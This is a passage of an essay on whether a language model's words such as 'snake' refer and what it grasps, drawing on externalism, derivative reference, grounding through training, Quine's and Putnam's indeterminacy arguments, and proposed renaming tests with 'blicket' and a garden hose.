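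Most of this is compatible with conceptual role semantics as Block defines it, with perception and decision-making as part of the role. Lake and Murphy disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about how much remains when those parts are missing. Piantadosi and Hill think what remains is already meaning, only less rich. Lake and Murphy think a model cannot have the kind of meaning that people have without a representation of what a knife actually is. Sight can hardly be essential, since people blind from birth know a great deal about animals, but they can touch a snake or hear one move, and they have their own reasons for wanting to know where it is. Of the five requirements, speaking from one's own goals is the one that more text or photographs would do least to meet.

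## Whether a model's word "snake" refers to snakes

Even if a model has learned every relation between "snake" and other words, one can still ask whether the word refers to snakes when the model produces it. Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Adder" and "common viper" refer to the same species but differ in sense. Philosophers long held that sense determines reference, so that "adder" refers to whatever fits the speaker's idea of an adder.

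The reverse case, in which two people share the same beliefs but refer to different animals, is a problem for this tradition. In Britain, "adder" means the common viper, which is venomous. In parts of the United States, people use it for the hognose snake, which hisses but is nearly harmless. A person in Yorkshire and a person in Ohio might each have picked up the word in conversation and know only that adders are snakes that hiss and should be left alone. Their beliefs match, and neither could pick out an adder in a zoo. Yet when each of them says "There are adders in these woods", they are talking about different animals, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

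### Reference through history

The two speakers differ in where they learned the word and in what people there use it to name. Externalism about reference is the view that such facts outside a speaker's head help determine what a word refers to. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made it the dominant view in the philosophy of language from the 1970s on.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply it to language models. They explain it with an invented student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, a false claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved this. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. The message is false, so it must be about Peano, although Luke knows almost nothing about him and could not tell him from Gödel. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be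 true.

In Kripke's account, someone first names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and each later use refers to the thing at the start of the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen call this an idealization, since most words, including "snake," have more diffuse origins.

Putnam's best-known case is Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of something else, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about the liquid. But "water" referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used the word for. Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they call an elm a beech. Similarly, a hiker who calls a grass snake an adder is wrong, as a herpetologist could confirm.

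### What a model could inherit

The usual argument that a model's words don't refer is that models receive only strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second point but reply that the training text is "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". People who had encountered snakes, or had learned the word from others who had, wrote the sentences about snakes. Luke can use "Peano" to refer to Peano without knowing the name's history, and perhaps a model can use "snake" to refer to snakes in the same way.

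They contrast Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same sentence about Peano. The ants have said nothing, because no chain leads from Peano to the tracks. A model's output is at least not an accident of that kind. This argument sidesteps the octopus test. Bender and Koller asked whether a learner could work out meanings from form, whereas the question here is whether the words it produces refer to anything. An octopus that had never come across a coconut might still send a message about coconuts.

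All this depends on whether the chain from snakes through people to the model is of the right kind. For an externalist, that depends largely on whether the model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen consider several reasons to think it doesn't. If members must draw the usual inferences, such as from "snake" to "animal", a model should be able to, since models are best at learning connections between words. If members must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, Luke doesn't qualify either. A weaker requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Children meet this requirement, unlike ants, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can.

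Ambiguity raises a further problem. When a person says "The plumber reached for the snake", their intention seems to determine that "snake" means the tool. Mandelkern and Linzen, who use the example of "kiwi" as fruit or bird, answer that the surrounding words can determine the meaning, and that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its senses. This lets an observer tell which sense fits.

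Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. He learns to exchange messages, some about Peano and some asking to be let out. Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined the speech community and refers to Peano, but that may be partly because he is a human being who wants to get out.

Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately set aside the question of whether the model itself refers. A word can refer even if whatever produced it does not. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give an example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* If a loose page of a biography flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy traces back to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

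Lederman and Mahowald extend this to new sentences. A program that picks words at random from human writing produces words that refer, because each is a copy of a word somebody wrote. If the words happen to form a sentence, however, the sentence means nothing, because only chance put them together. Correct grammar is not enough to make a sentence meaningful either, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. They suggest that the model's output must depend on whether its training text makes sense, so that sensible text leads to sensible output and gibberish would lead to gibberish. Current models seem to meet this condition. A sentence about snakes that nobody has written before can then be meaningful, even if it is false, without the model having any beliefs or intentions.

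But if even a photocopy of a field guide refers to snakes in this way, this kind of reference cannot be what separates understanding a word from associating it with other words.

### Objections to inherited reference

Internalists look for meaning in the minds of speakers instead of in links between words and the world. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy gave an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but object to drawing general conclusions from it about reference in models. The restriction matters because "Peano" is a person's name, while "snake" is a word for a kind of animal. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, also draws on Kripke to argue that the names in a model's output refer, and suggests ways to extend the argument to words for kinds. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*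 (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. "Snake" is still a more favourable case than "justice", because the chain behind the word starts with real animals and includes experts.

Other critics think that a word's history is not enough to make even a name refer. *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) argues that the bare history of a word, as Mandelkern and Linzen conceive of it, cannot ground reference. Anyone who thinks that speakers must also intend to continue the chain will agree. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, denying that deference to other speakers could replace a model's missing intentions or that conceptual roles could supply meaning without them. It allows that people can still gain true beliefs from a model's output. On this view, a hiker could learn from a chatbot how to treat a snakebite even though the chatbot's sentences meant nothing.

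In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) asks whether the model itself understands, rather than whether its words refer. Titus proposes that a system understands only if the meanings of its states help to causally explain its behavior. A person who hears "snake!" and jumps back meets this condition, because the word's meaning explains the jump. For language models, Titus prefers a simpler explanation, the Statistical Hypothesis. People place words according to what they mean, so word placement correlates with meaning, and a model that tracks only placement will produce text that looks meaningful.

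One of the paper's examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, though this can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A psychologist found in 2017 that word vectors reproduce the mistake, with the vector for Linda's description lying closer to the one for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". Titus argues that this happens because descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist". This explanation doesn't require any grasp of what a feminist is, so the result need not mean that people and vectors reason alike.

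The argument depends on a distinction between carrying information and having the function of carrying it. A shed skin carries information about the snake that left it, but informing anybody is not its function. Titus does not think that adding pictures gives a model's words this function. A photograph can share a property with what it shows, as when a picture of a banknote has square corners. But in most photographs the note lies at an angle and its corners are not square, so a model that links images to captions will learn whatever patterns of pixels go with the caption. The argument is stronger for snakes because they can take almost any shape.

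This is an argument from simplicity, and Titus acknowledges that it does not prove that models lack understanding. It leaves the burden of proof with those who think models understand. It also does not rule out Mandelkern and Linzen's view, because a model that merely reflects the meaning in human text might still produce words that refer, just as the photocopier does.

### How training might give a model's vectors a reference

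Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that training can supply the function that Titus finds missing. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them connect a representation to another representation: a sensory image, other words, a conversation partner's understanding or a database. One can then ask what makes that second representation about the world. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to a thing. Harnad's proposal to ground words in the senses therefore does not explain what makes a sensory image of a snake about snakes.

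They illustrate this with a device that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next has far more information about snakes than a text-only model, including how they look, sound and feel. But it still learns from records of other people's encounters, so on this account the extra information does not automatically make it better able to refer to snakes.

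According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something in the world when it carries information about that thing and, in the system's history, selection or learning favoured the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. Suppose monkeys have a brain state that triggers an alarm call, and evolution preserved that state because it correlated with snakes. If a stick triggers the state, the monkey has mistaken the stick for a snake. The state still represents snakes even if most alarms are false, because a needless alarm does much less harm than a bite.

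Text gives a model information about snakes, though only through the people who wrote it. Most people likewise know about uranium only from others. Selection for tracking snakes is harder to find, because next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to the training that follows. People rank a model's answers by how helpful, harmless and truthful they are, and a second program learns to predict the rankings and uses its predictions to reward the model. Whether "Slow worms are snakes" is a truthful answer depends on what slow worms are. Inside the network are features, patterns of activity that each respond to a particular concept. If this training strengthens a feature because it helps the model give true answers about snakes, then tracking snakes becomes the feature's function.

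Critics disagree about how much this later training changes. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. Titus looked at InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. It scored twice as high as GPT-3 for truthfulness, but nearly all of the gain came from answers such as "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have been wrong. Those results concern models from 2022. The objection is weaker where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, but no software checks what a model writes about snakes against real snakes.

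The people who rank the answers also pose a problem, because they can only reward what they believe is true. Many people believe that a young rattlesnake's bite is worse than an adult's, although adults usually inject more venom. If the raters share this belief, the training will favour a feature that tracks what raters think about snakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the instructions are to reward truth, not the raters' opinions. But their account depends on what the training actually selected for, and the instructions don't guarantee that it selected for truth.

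Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that next-token prediction alone may sometimes be enough to ground a model's words. Because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed internal features that represent the state of the board. When researchers changed these features, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. But writing about snakes is less tightly constrained than Othello, whose rules fix which moves are legal, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains.

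A prompt can also provide a temporary source of reference. After a few examples of colour words paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could produce codes for other colour words. Whether a code was correct depended on the colour itself, so the examples set a standard outside language that lasted only for the conversation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière write in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, that some robots now learn from images, language and their own movements together. Internal states in these systems persist because they help the robot act successfully. This makes a stronger case for reference than attaching a language model to a robot body, since the model's training need not be connected to the robot's. They also think a model's states might represent things that don't match human concepts. What looks like a feature for snakes might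 represent something useful for prediction that people have no word for.

In reply to the post, a reader asked how this differs from a simple automatic controller, whose settings engineers also adjust until it works. The comparison doesn't damage Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because they deny that reference amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would at least mean that a model can be wrong about snakes, and not only about which token comes next. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that any condition philosophers state is just another description, not grounding itself. That is true of theories in general, but a theory of digestion, for example, can still be correct even though it only describes digestion.

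### A snake that nobody has named

A model's word can inherit its reference only if there is an earlier use to inherit it from. Suppose a museum gives a model the scale counts, colours and places of capture of several thousand preserved snakes. The model classifies forty of them as a species nobody has recognised, and labels it the "Orrin ridge snake". Nobody has used this name before or singled out these forty snakes as a group, so the name can't inherit its reference from earlier use.

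Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. In a harder version, the thing named is also new, because the model draws a picture out of text characters and then names its parts. They did not test how reliably models can do this, but assume success and ask what would follow.

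If models are only a technology for passing on what people have written, the reference of a new name must come from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald find fault with each candidate:

- The people who gave feedback in training might supply it, but models without such training can presumably coin names too.
- The developers might have intended all output to be meaningful, much as a thermometer's maker intends it to show temperatures nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
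- The person who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer. But if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, the output would seem to refer just as well.
- Readers might supply the reference, which the two authors consider the most promising reply. But readers can make equally good sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, and those mean nothing.

The prompt is a better answer in the museum case than this suggests, because a curator who asks for names intends to adopt whatever the model proposes. It works less well when a model runs for days without supervision and coins the name in notes that nobody reads.

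The words in the model's description, "forty snakes from this valley with 19 rows of scales", already have histories, so the description could pick out the right animals without any new chain. The name might then get its reference from the description, but something must still make the name stand for what the description picks out, as an intention does in people.

Lederman and Mahowald take seriously the possibility that the model has such an intention. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A desire for coffee explains a purchase far more simply than cell biology does, but a desire to fall explains an apple's movement no better than gravity does. Assuming that a model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains its answers and predicts how it would answer further questions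 about her. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have intentions. Someone who rejects it can deny that the new names refer, but must then treat sentences that seem clear as meaningless.

### Whether an experiment could decide

The positions differ on whether a model's old and new words refer. Apart from the discussion of novel reference, their defenders did not address new names, so the verdicts on new names are extensions of their views.

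| Position | "Snake" | "Orrin ridge snake" | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and community | refers if the model belongs to the community | refers if the model can start a chain of use | the model's relation to other speakers |
| Derivative reference only | refers, as a photocopy does | refers only if some person's intentions supply it | whether the name occurs in the training text |
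| Selection in training | refers if training favoured a feature for tracking snakes | refers if such features lie behind the name | what the features do and why they persisted |
| Statistical Hypothesis | reflects human meaning without understanding | the same | whether word placement explains the output |
| Intentions required, and models lack them | meaningless | meaningless | whether models have intentions |
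| Interpretationism | may refer through the model's own intentions | the same | whether assuming intentions predicts behaviour |

No test of a model's answers alone could separate all of these, because each is compatible with the same sentences about snakes. Externalists hold that even complete knowledge of a model's internal numbers would not be enough. British writers on vipers and American writers on hognose snakes could, by coincidence, produce the same text about "adders", word for word. Models trained on the two copies could then have identical internal numbers, yet "adder" would refer to vipers in one model and hognose snakes in the other.

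Experiments can provide evidence on the narrower disagreements. Lederman and Mahowald suggest training a model on a controlled body of text to make sure that a name it coins is new. Researchers could then check whether the model keeps using the name for the same thing. Consistent use would favour interpretationism somewhat, though defenders of the other views could accept the result. To test the Statistical Hypothesis, Titus recommends starting with a proposed account of what a network's internal states mean. Researchers then look for the matching states, alter them and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. A 2021 study did this with BERT, but only after training it on hand-labelled sentences to detect the structures in question. The account would also have to predict the changes better than one based only on the placement of words.

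It is difficult to tell whether a model's use of "snake" tracks snakes or what people write about them, because what people write about snakes is mostly true. A model that repeated the false belief about rattlesnakes would seem to be tracking what people write, but a model that corrected it would not necessarily be tracking snakes, since it might have learned the correction from herpetologists' published findings.

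## What renaming snakes would and would not show

A renaming test, meant to show whether a model has learned something about snakes or only about the word "snake", could take three forms. Researchers could replace "snake" with "blicket", an invented word with no prior use, throughout the training text and train a model on the result. They could also tell an already trained model, in the prompt, that the word for snakes is now "blicket". Or they could tell it that "snake" now means a garden hose, in which case the meaning the word had in training may interfere with the new one.

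### Relabelling the training text

Relabelling a word means replacing it with another label everywhere, which leaves its relations to other words unchanged. In the toy table of word pairs, the row for "snake" would become the row for "blicket", with the same score of 4.64 for "hiss".

A transformer takes one more step, because it stores numbers for each token. It has an input table with a starting vector for every token and an output table that it uses to score every possible next token. Everything between the two tables works on vectors and makes no use of the tokens' names. Suppose that the input table contains these made-up entries, and that someone exchanges the rows for "snake" and "blicket":

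| Token | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| snake | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.5) |
| blicket | (0.1, −0.5) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| hiss | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

If the output table gets the same exchange, "The blicket began to" sends the same vectors through the network as "The snake began to" did before. If "hiss" had a probability of 0.3, it has 0.3 again, and the penalty in training is again 1.74 bits. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, states this as a lemma:

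log P_θ(z) = log P_θ′(π(z))

Here z is a text, π is the relabelling, θ is the model's internal numbers, and θ′ is the same numbers with the rows rearranged to match. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) prove in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* that the symmetry holds for a complete GPT-type model, from the input table to the output table.

Those results are about finished models, but training preserves the symmetry too. Training starts from random numbers, so for an exact match "blicket" has to start with the random vector that "snake" would have had. If it starts with a different one, the two models differ only as two training runs on the same text would. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. If the labels are interchangeable in the data and the starting numbers favour none of them, training never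 introduces a preference for one. English words are not interchangeable, so the theorem does not apply to English directly, but the reason behind it does: the training procedure has no access to what a label looks like to a reader.

The symmetry is exact only under two conditions, which real text would not quite meet. First, the new label must be unused. If it were "rope", the model would learn one vector for both snakes and ropes. Even "blicket" is not entirely unused, because psychologists have long used it as a made-up name in experiments with children. Second, the replacement must cover every use of the word, including "blicket the drain" and "that blicket in accounting". An editor who replaced only the references to animals would change more than the label, because the edit would separate the senses of "snake" for the model.

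The new word's tokens and spelling must not provide clues either. If the software splits "blicket" into "bl" and "icket", the model has to predict two tokens instead of one, and the second also appears in "cricket" and "thicket". "Snake" rhymes with "lake", has five letters, and begins with a letter that both looks and sounds like a snake. Children's alphabet books often emphasise that letter, and relabelling would make nonsense of text about any of these features. Sahasrabudhe similarly warns that software may split reversed text slightly differently, so the equality is only approximate.

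Apart from such leaks, the outcome is certain in advance. A model that understood snakes would, after relabelling, understand them under the name "blicket", and a model that only associated "snake" with "hiss" would associate "blicket" with "hiss". In terms of probability:

P(no change | the model understands) / P(no change | the model only associates) = 1 / 1 = 1

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, even one as striking as a fluent paragraph about the venom of blickets.

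### Whether anything in the table is about snakes

Defenders of the relational view take the symmetry as proof that names are arbitrary. If English speakers had always said "blicket" instead of "snake", they would understand snakes just as well. *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, a blog post by jackmastermind, describes a case in which this is clearly right. Someone who learns how a rook moves and where it starts knows what a rook is, whether the label is "rook" or a Chinese character, because the piece is defined entirely by its role in the game. But an English listener could not learn that the Chinese word for "dog" means dogs from any list of the strings in which it occurs, as with Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

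"Snake" is more like "dog" than like "rook", so the other side can reply that if the whole table stays the same under any label, nothing in the table makes it about snakes. On its own, this reply is only an assertion, but three philosophical arguments support it. They reverse the thought experiment by keeping the words and changing what they stand for.

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl instead. A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there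 is also a part of one, such as an ear, so the speaker's answers fit this guess equally well. Quine concluded that there is no fact, even an undiscovered one, about which translation is correct.

Quine argued that even a translator who can point at rabbits cannot determine whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. If he is right, no table of words could settle whether "snake" stands for snakes or for undetached snake parts in a text-only model, which has nothing to point at. But the argument also applies to herpetologists. If their word "snake" is indeterminate too, the argument cannot show that models lack something that people have. Quine remarked in *Word and Object* (1960) that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits is assuming that the speaker is enough like the linguist to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts.

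Putnam's permutation argument is more radical, since it replaces snakes with things that have nothing to do with them. Take an invented world that contains a snake, a mouse that the snake eats, and a garden hose. Now let every expression that concerned the snake concern the hose, and every expression that concerned the mouse concern the snake:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
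|---|---|---|
| "Sid" | the snake | the hose |
| "Mo" | the mouse | the snake |
| "is a snake" | true of the snake | true of the hose |
| "eats" | holds between the snake and the mouse | holds between the hose and the snake |

"Sid is a snake" and "Sid eats Mo" are true on both interpretations, and "Mo is a snake" is false on both. The shifted "eats" stands for a list of pairs chosen to produce these truth values, not for eating. Because the names and the predicates shift together, no sentence changes its truth value, however many there are.

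Putnam extended this argument from which sentences are actually true to which would be true in each possible situation. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) gives his example. "Cat\*" refers to cherries in situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, to cats where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks otherwise. With a matching definition of "mat\*", the sentence "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same situations as "A cat is on a mat". So even someone who knew which sentences were true in each possible situation could not work out from this what the words refer to.

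The obvious response is that "snake" refers to snakes because snakes caused people to use the word. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because its sentences, including the word "cause", can be reinterpreted like any others. This answer is less convincing than the permutation argument itself. An externalist can say that the causal connection makes "snake" refer to snakes whether or not anybody writes a theory about it.

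The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world rules out the far-fetched interpretations. Most collections of things are arbitrary, such as one containing all snakes in Ohio and every hose sold on a Tuesday. A few have boundaries that reflect real similarities and differences, and only those are eligible as referents. Snakes share ancestry and much of their anatomy, so they are more eligible than almost any rival collection. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. If Lewis is right, a model's words could refer to snakes without any extra information in the text, but they would do so because of a fact about snakes, not about the table.

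Abbott and Hauser doubt that changing the reference of a single word can produce such an example. If "snake" referred to hoses while "eats" and "mice" kept their usual reference, "Snakes eat mice" would be false. Putnam's argument works only because it changes the reference of all the words together.

### Whether a rich structure fits in only one way

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more general objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that, given enough objects, one can define relations among them with any structure. Suppose a text describes which animals eat which others among a buzzard, an adder, a grass snake and a frog. One can define a relation with the same structure on four teaspoons by matching each spoon to an animal and listing the corresponding pairs. If one can conclude from a model's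 numbers only that some relations or other have this structure, one can conclude only that the world contains enough objects.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the same worry about studies that find a match between a model's internal states and something in the world, such as the arrangement of colours. Such matches are easy to find, and some may be coincidences. Others may arise because the model's states match a pattern in text that itself matches the arrangement of colours.

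Not everyone thinks that Newman's objection succeeds. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes the claim that some relations with a certain structure exist from knowledge of the structure of the relations that actually hold between objects. The claim amounts only to a count of objects, whereas the knowledge is far from trivial, even though it leaves open which objects they are. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) draws on Quine to suggest that structure may be the most that anyone can hope to know. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell already had a reply, because he held that people perceive some relations directly. This reply does not extend to a text-only model's knowledge of relations among animals, because the only relations the model receives directly are those among tokens, such as their order.

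The relational side has a better answer, which is to restrict which relations count. If "eats" has to mean eating, the pattern cannot fit a set of teaspoons, because teaspoons do not eat each other. Even if "eats" can mean any relation that was not invented to make the pattern fit, the pattern may fit the world in very few ways, perhaps only one.

For example, the labels A, B, C and D can be matched to the buzzard, adder, grass snake and frog in 24 ways. Suppose we learn from the text only that A eats B, C and D, and that B and C each eat D. Then A must be the buzzard and D the frog, but B and C could be the adder and the grass snake in either order, so two matchings remain. If we also learn that C grows longer than B, then C must be the grass snake. Ten labels can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, but there are also many more relations to rule matchings out. Real vocabularies are large and uneven,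 with far more words for animals that people fear or keep than for those they ignore, so quite possibly no large rearrangement of a vocabulary would preserve all its relations.

Swapping only a few words may make little detectable difference. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) treats the words that can complete "My pet is a" as interchangeable, because swapping them across many contexts of that kind leaves the predictions, taken together, essentially unchanged. Longer texts would soon reveal differences between "cat" and "hamster", but they might never do so for the names of two obscure species of green snake that appear only in lists.

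Researchers can test whether the pattern is distinctive enough in practice, for instance by matching words to pictures without any captions. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that systems trained separately on text and on images arrive at similar arrangements. They reject the conclusion that the shared arrangement reflects a fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the training methods, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of life on Earth, where people produced all the data.

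A unique fit would answer Newman's objection, because teaspoons would no longer fit, but it would not by itself make the model's word refer to snakes. An unread diary in an unknown script might fit the events of only one person's life, but the fit has no effect until somebody uses it. Williams treats use as the deciding condition. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On the usual account, this pattern is a map because the rat relies on it to plan a route and gets lost if it is wrong. So Williams asks whether a model's success at some task depends on the match with the world. Relabelling cannot test this, because it changes neither the match nor the success.

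### Telling a model that snakes are blickets

Unlike relabelling, a prompt can give snakes a new name that lacks the old word's associations. Suppose a user tells a trained model, "From now on, the word for snakes is 'blicket'," and then asks whether it is safe to pick up a blicket. In training, "blicket" never occurred near "venom" or "bite", so a program that only looked up which words had appeared near "blicket" would have no basis for an answer.

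*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) distinguishes tasks that depend only on relations within the prompt from tasks that depend on memorised associations. In a task of the first kind, if *a* was followed by *b* earlier in the prompt and *a* occurs again, the answer is *b*, and the same mechanism solves the task when the letters are *u* and *v*. In a task of the second kind, changing the labels without regard to the associations produces a different task. Relabelling the training text moves the memorised associations to the new name, but announcing a new name in a prompt leaves them attached to "snake", so the model has to transfer them to the new name.

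An answer that warns about fangs would therefore be evidence against the claim that a model only links one token to another, but it would show little more. The prompt contains the word "snake", so a model could in effect substitute it for "blicket" and continue by association as usual. A harder test would leave out "snake" and describe blickets as legless reptiles that swallow their prey whole. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) goes further by giving every token a new random identity in each sequence during training, so the model cannot memorise what any token stands for.

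### Calling a hose a snake

Psychologists have long tested children by giving familiar names to the wrong things. Jean Piaget thought that young children take a name to be part of the thing, like its size or colour. Lev Vygotsky reported that children who had agreed to call a dog a cow would also agree that this "cow" gives milk, so they seemed to follow the word rather than the animal.

Rosenblum and Pinker (1983), in *Word Magic Revisited*, doubted that children are so confused. They tested 24 children aged four and five, half of whom spoke both Hebrew and English. The children learned to call a toy table a "shig", a boat a "cow" and a giraffe a "truck". Then they answered questions such as "Does this 'cow' have legs or a smokestack?" Virtually all the children did these tasks without error, although only 11 of the 24 had said yes when the experimenter asked beforehand whether one can call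 a boat a cow.

The same design works for snakes and hoses. The prompt could be, "In this conversation, 'snake' means a garden hose and nothing else." The table gives the answers to expect from a model that follows the word, keeping its prior meaning, and from one that follows the concept assigned in the prompt.

| Question | Follows the word | Follows the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Is a snake long? | yes | yes |
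| Can a snake be green? | yes | yes |
| Can a snake hiss? | yes | yes, if it leaks |
| Does a snake eat mice? | yes | no |
| Did this snake have a mother? | yes | no |
| Does a snake attach to a tap? | no | yes |
| Do shops sell snakes by the metre? | no | yes |

The words that make the animal vivid, "long", "green" and "hissing", are useless here. Suppose that either kind of model says yes to each of those questions 95% of the time. Every such answer has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and a thousand of them would prove as little as relabelling does. Now suppose that a model following the concept gives the hose answer to each of the last four questions 90% of the time, and a model following the word only 10%. One hose answer favours the concept by 9 to 1. Four of them favour it by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, if the answers are independent. (These percentages are invented. Answers from the same conversation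 are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.)

The hose example works because only "snake" changes meaning. In the prompt, "eats", "mother" and "tap" keep their usual meanings, which limits what the new "snake" can refer to. Putnam's shift would have changed those words as well, and no one could have detected the change by asking questions.

Open questions can show more than yes-or-no questions. A user might write that the gardener left the snake outside on the night of a hard frost, and ask what could go wrong. A model that follows the concept should mention that water could freeze and split the rubber, while one that follows the word should mention the danger to a cold-blooded animal. An answer could also mix the two, for example by describing a rubber snake that needs warmth to digest food, which would suggest that the prior meaning had interfered with the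 new one without fully replacing it.

A model that passes can apply what it has learned about hoses under a label that usually means something else, which takes more than a fixed link between tokens. But its knowledge of hoses also came from training, and passing does not show whether that knowledge is more than a richer kind of association, or whether "snake" in its answers refers to real hoses. Someone who thinks meaning consists in relations will call this understanding, while someone who thinks it needs contact with things will want further evidence, such as whether the model can find a real tap.

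### What a fair test needs

Most of the following rules come from the experiments on children and from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), which recommends testing models with methods from cognitive science.

- The questions must be ones on which the two hypotheses give different answers. Half of the answers should be yes and half no, as in the last four rows of the hose table, so that a model that always says no gets only half of them right. Rosenblum and Pinker also varied whether the legs or the smokestack came first.
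- The new use should have no head start. A garden hose is not ideal in this respect, because plumbers already use "snake" for a long flexible tool that they push down drains. A teapot would be better. A nonce word needs a check too, both for earlier uses and for how the software cuts it into tokens.
- The same questions belong in a control condition without any renaming. If a model thinks that ordinary hoses have mothers, its answer about the renamed hose reveals nothing. If it says yes to the tap question even when "snake" means a snake, the word "tap" may be doing the work.
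- The model must be able to take an unreal situation seriously. Rosenblum and Pinker first introduced a puppet from a country where everyone has blue hair and walks on their hands, and asked where its shoes would go. Without such a check, a failure might come from a reluctance to pretend.
- The instruction has to be clear. A child who says no to "Can you call a cow a tree?" may simply be reporting that English speakers don't, and a model asked about "snakes" may reasonably suppose that the user has gone back to the usual meaning.
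- The test items should be new, and there should be many of them in several wordings. Once the snake and the hose appear in enough published articles, a model could give the right answers from memory. Millière and Buckner point out that success on a familiar task can vanish after a trivial change, and also that a failure can have causes unrelated to the ability in question.
- The new name has to carry over to cases that the prompt did not mention. After the children had learned to call a small toy giraffe a "truck", the experimenter held up a larger one and asked what it was.

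## How models' knowledge of animals compares with people's

A model's answers about a renamed snake mean little unless its answers about ordinary snakes resemble people's. Psychologists have for decades used tasks that measure what people say about ordinary things, and researchers now give the same tasks to language models.

### What people list and what models list

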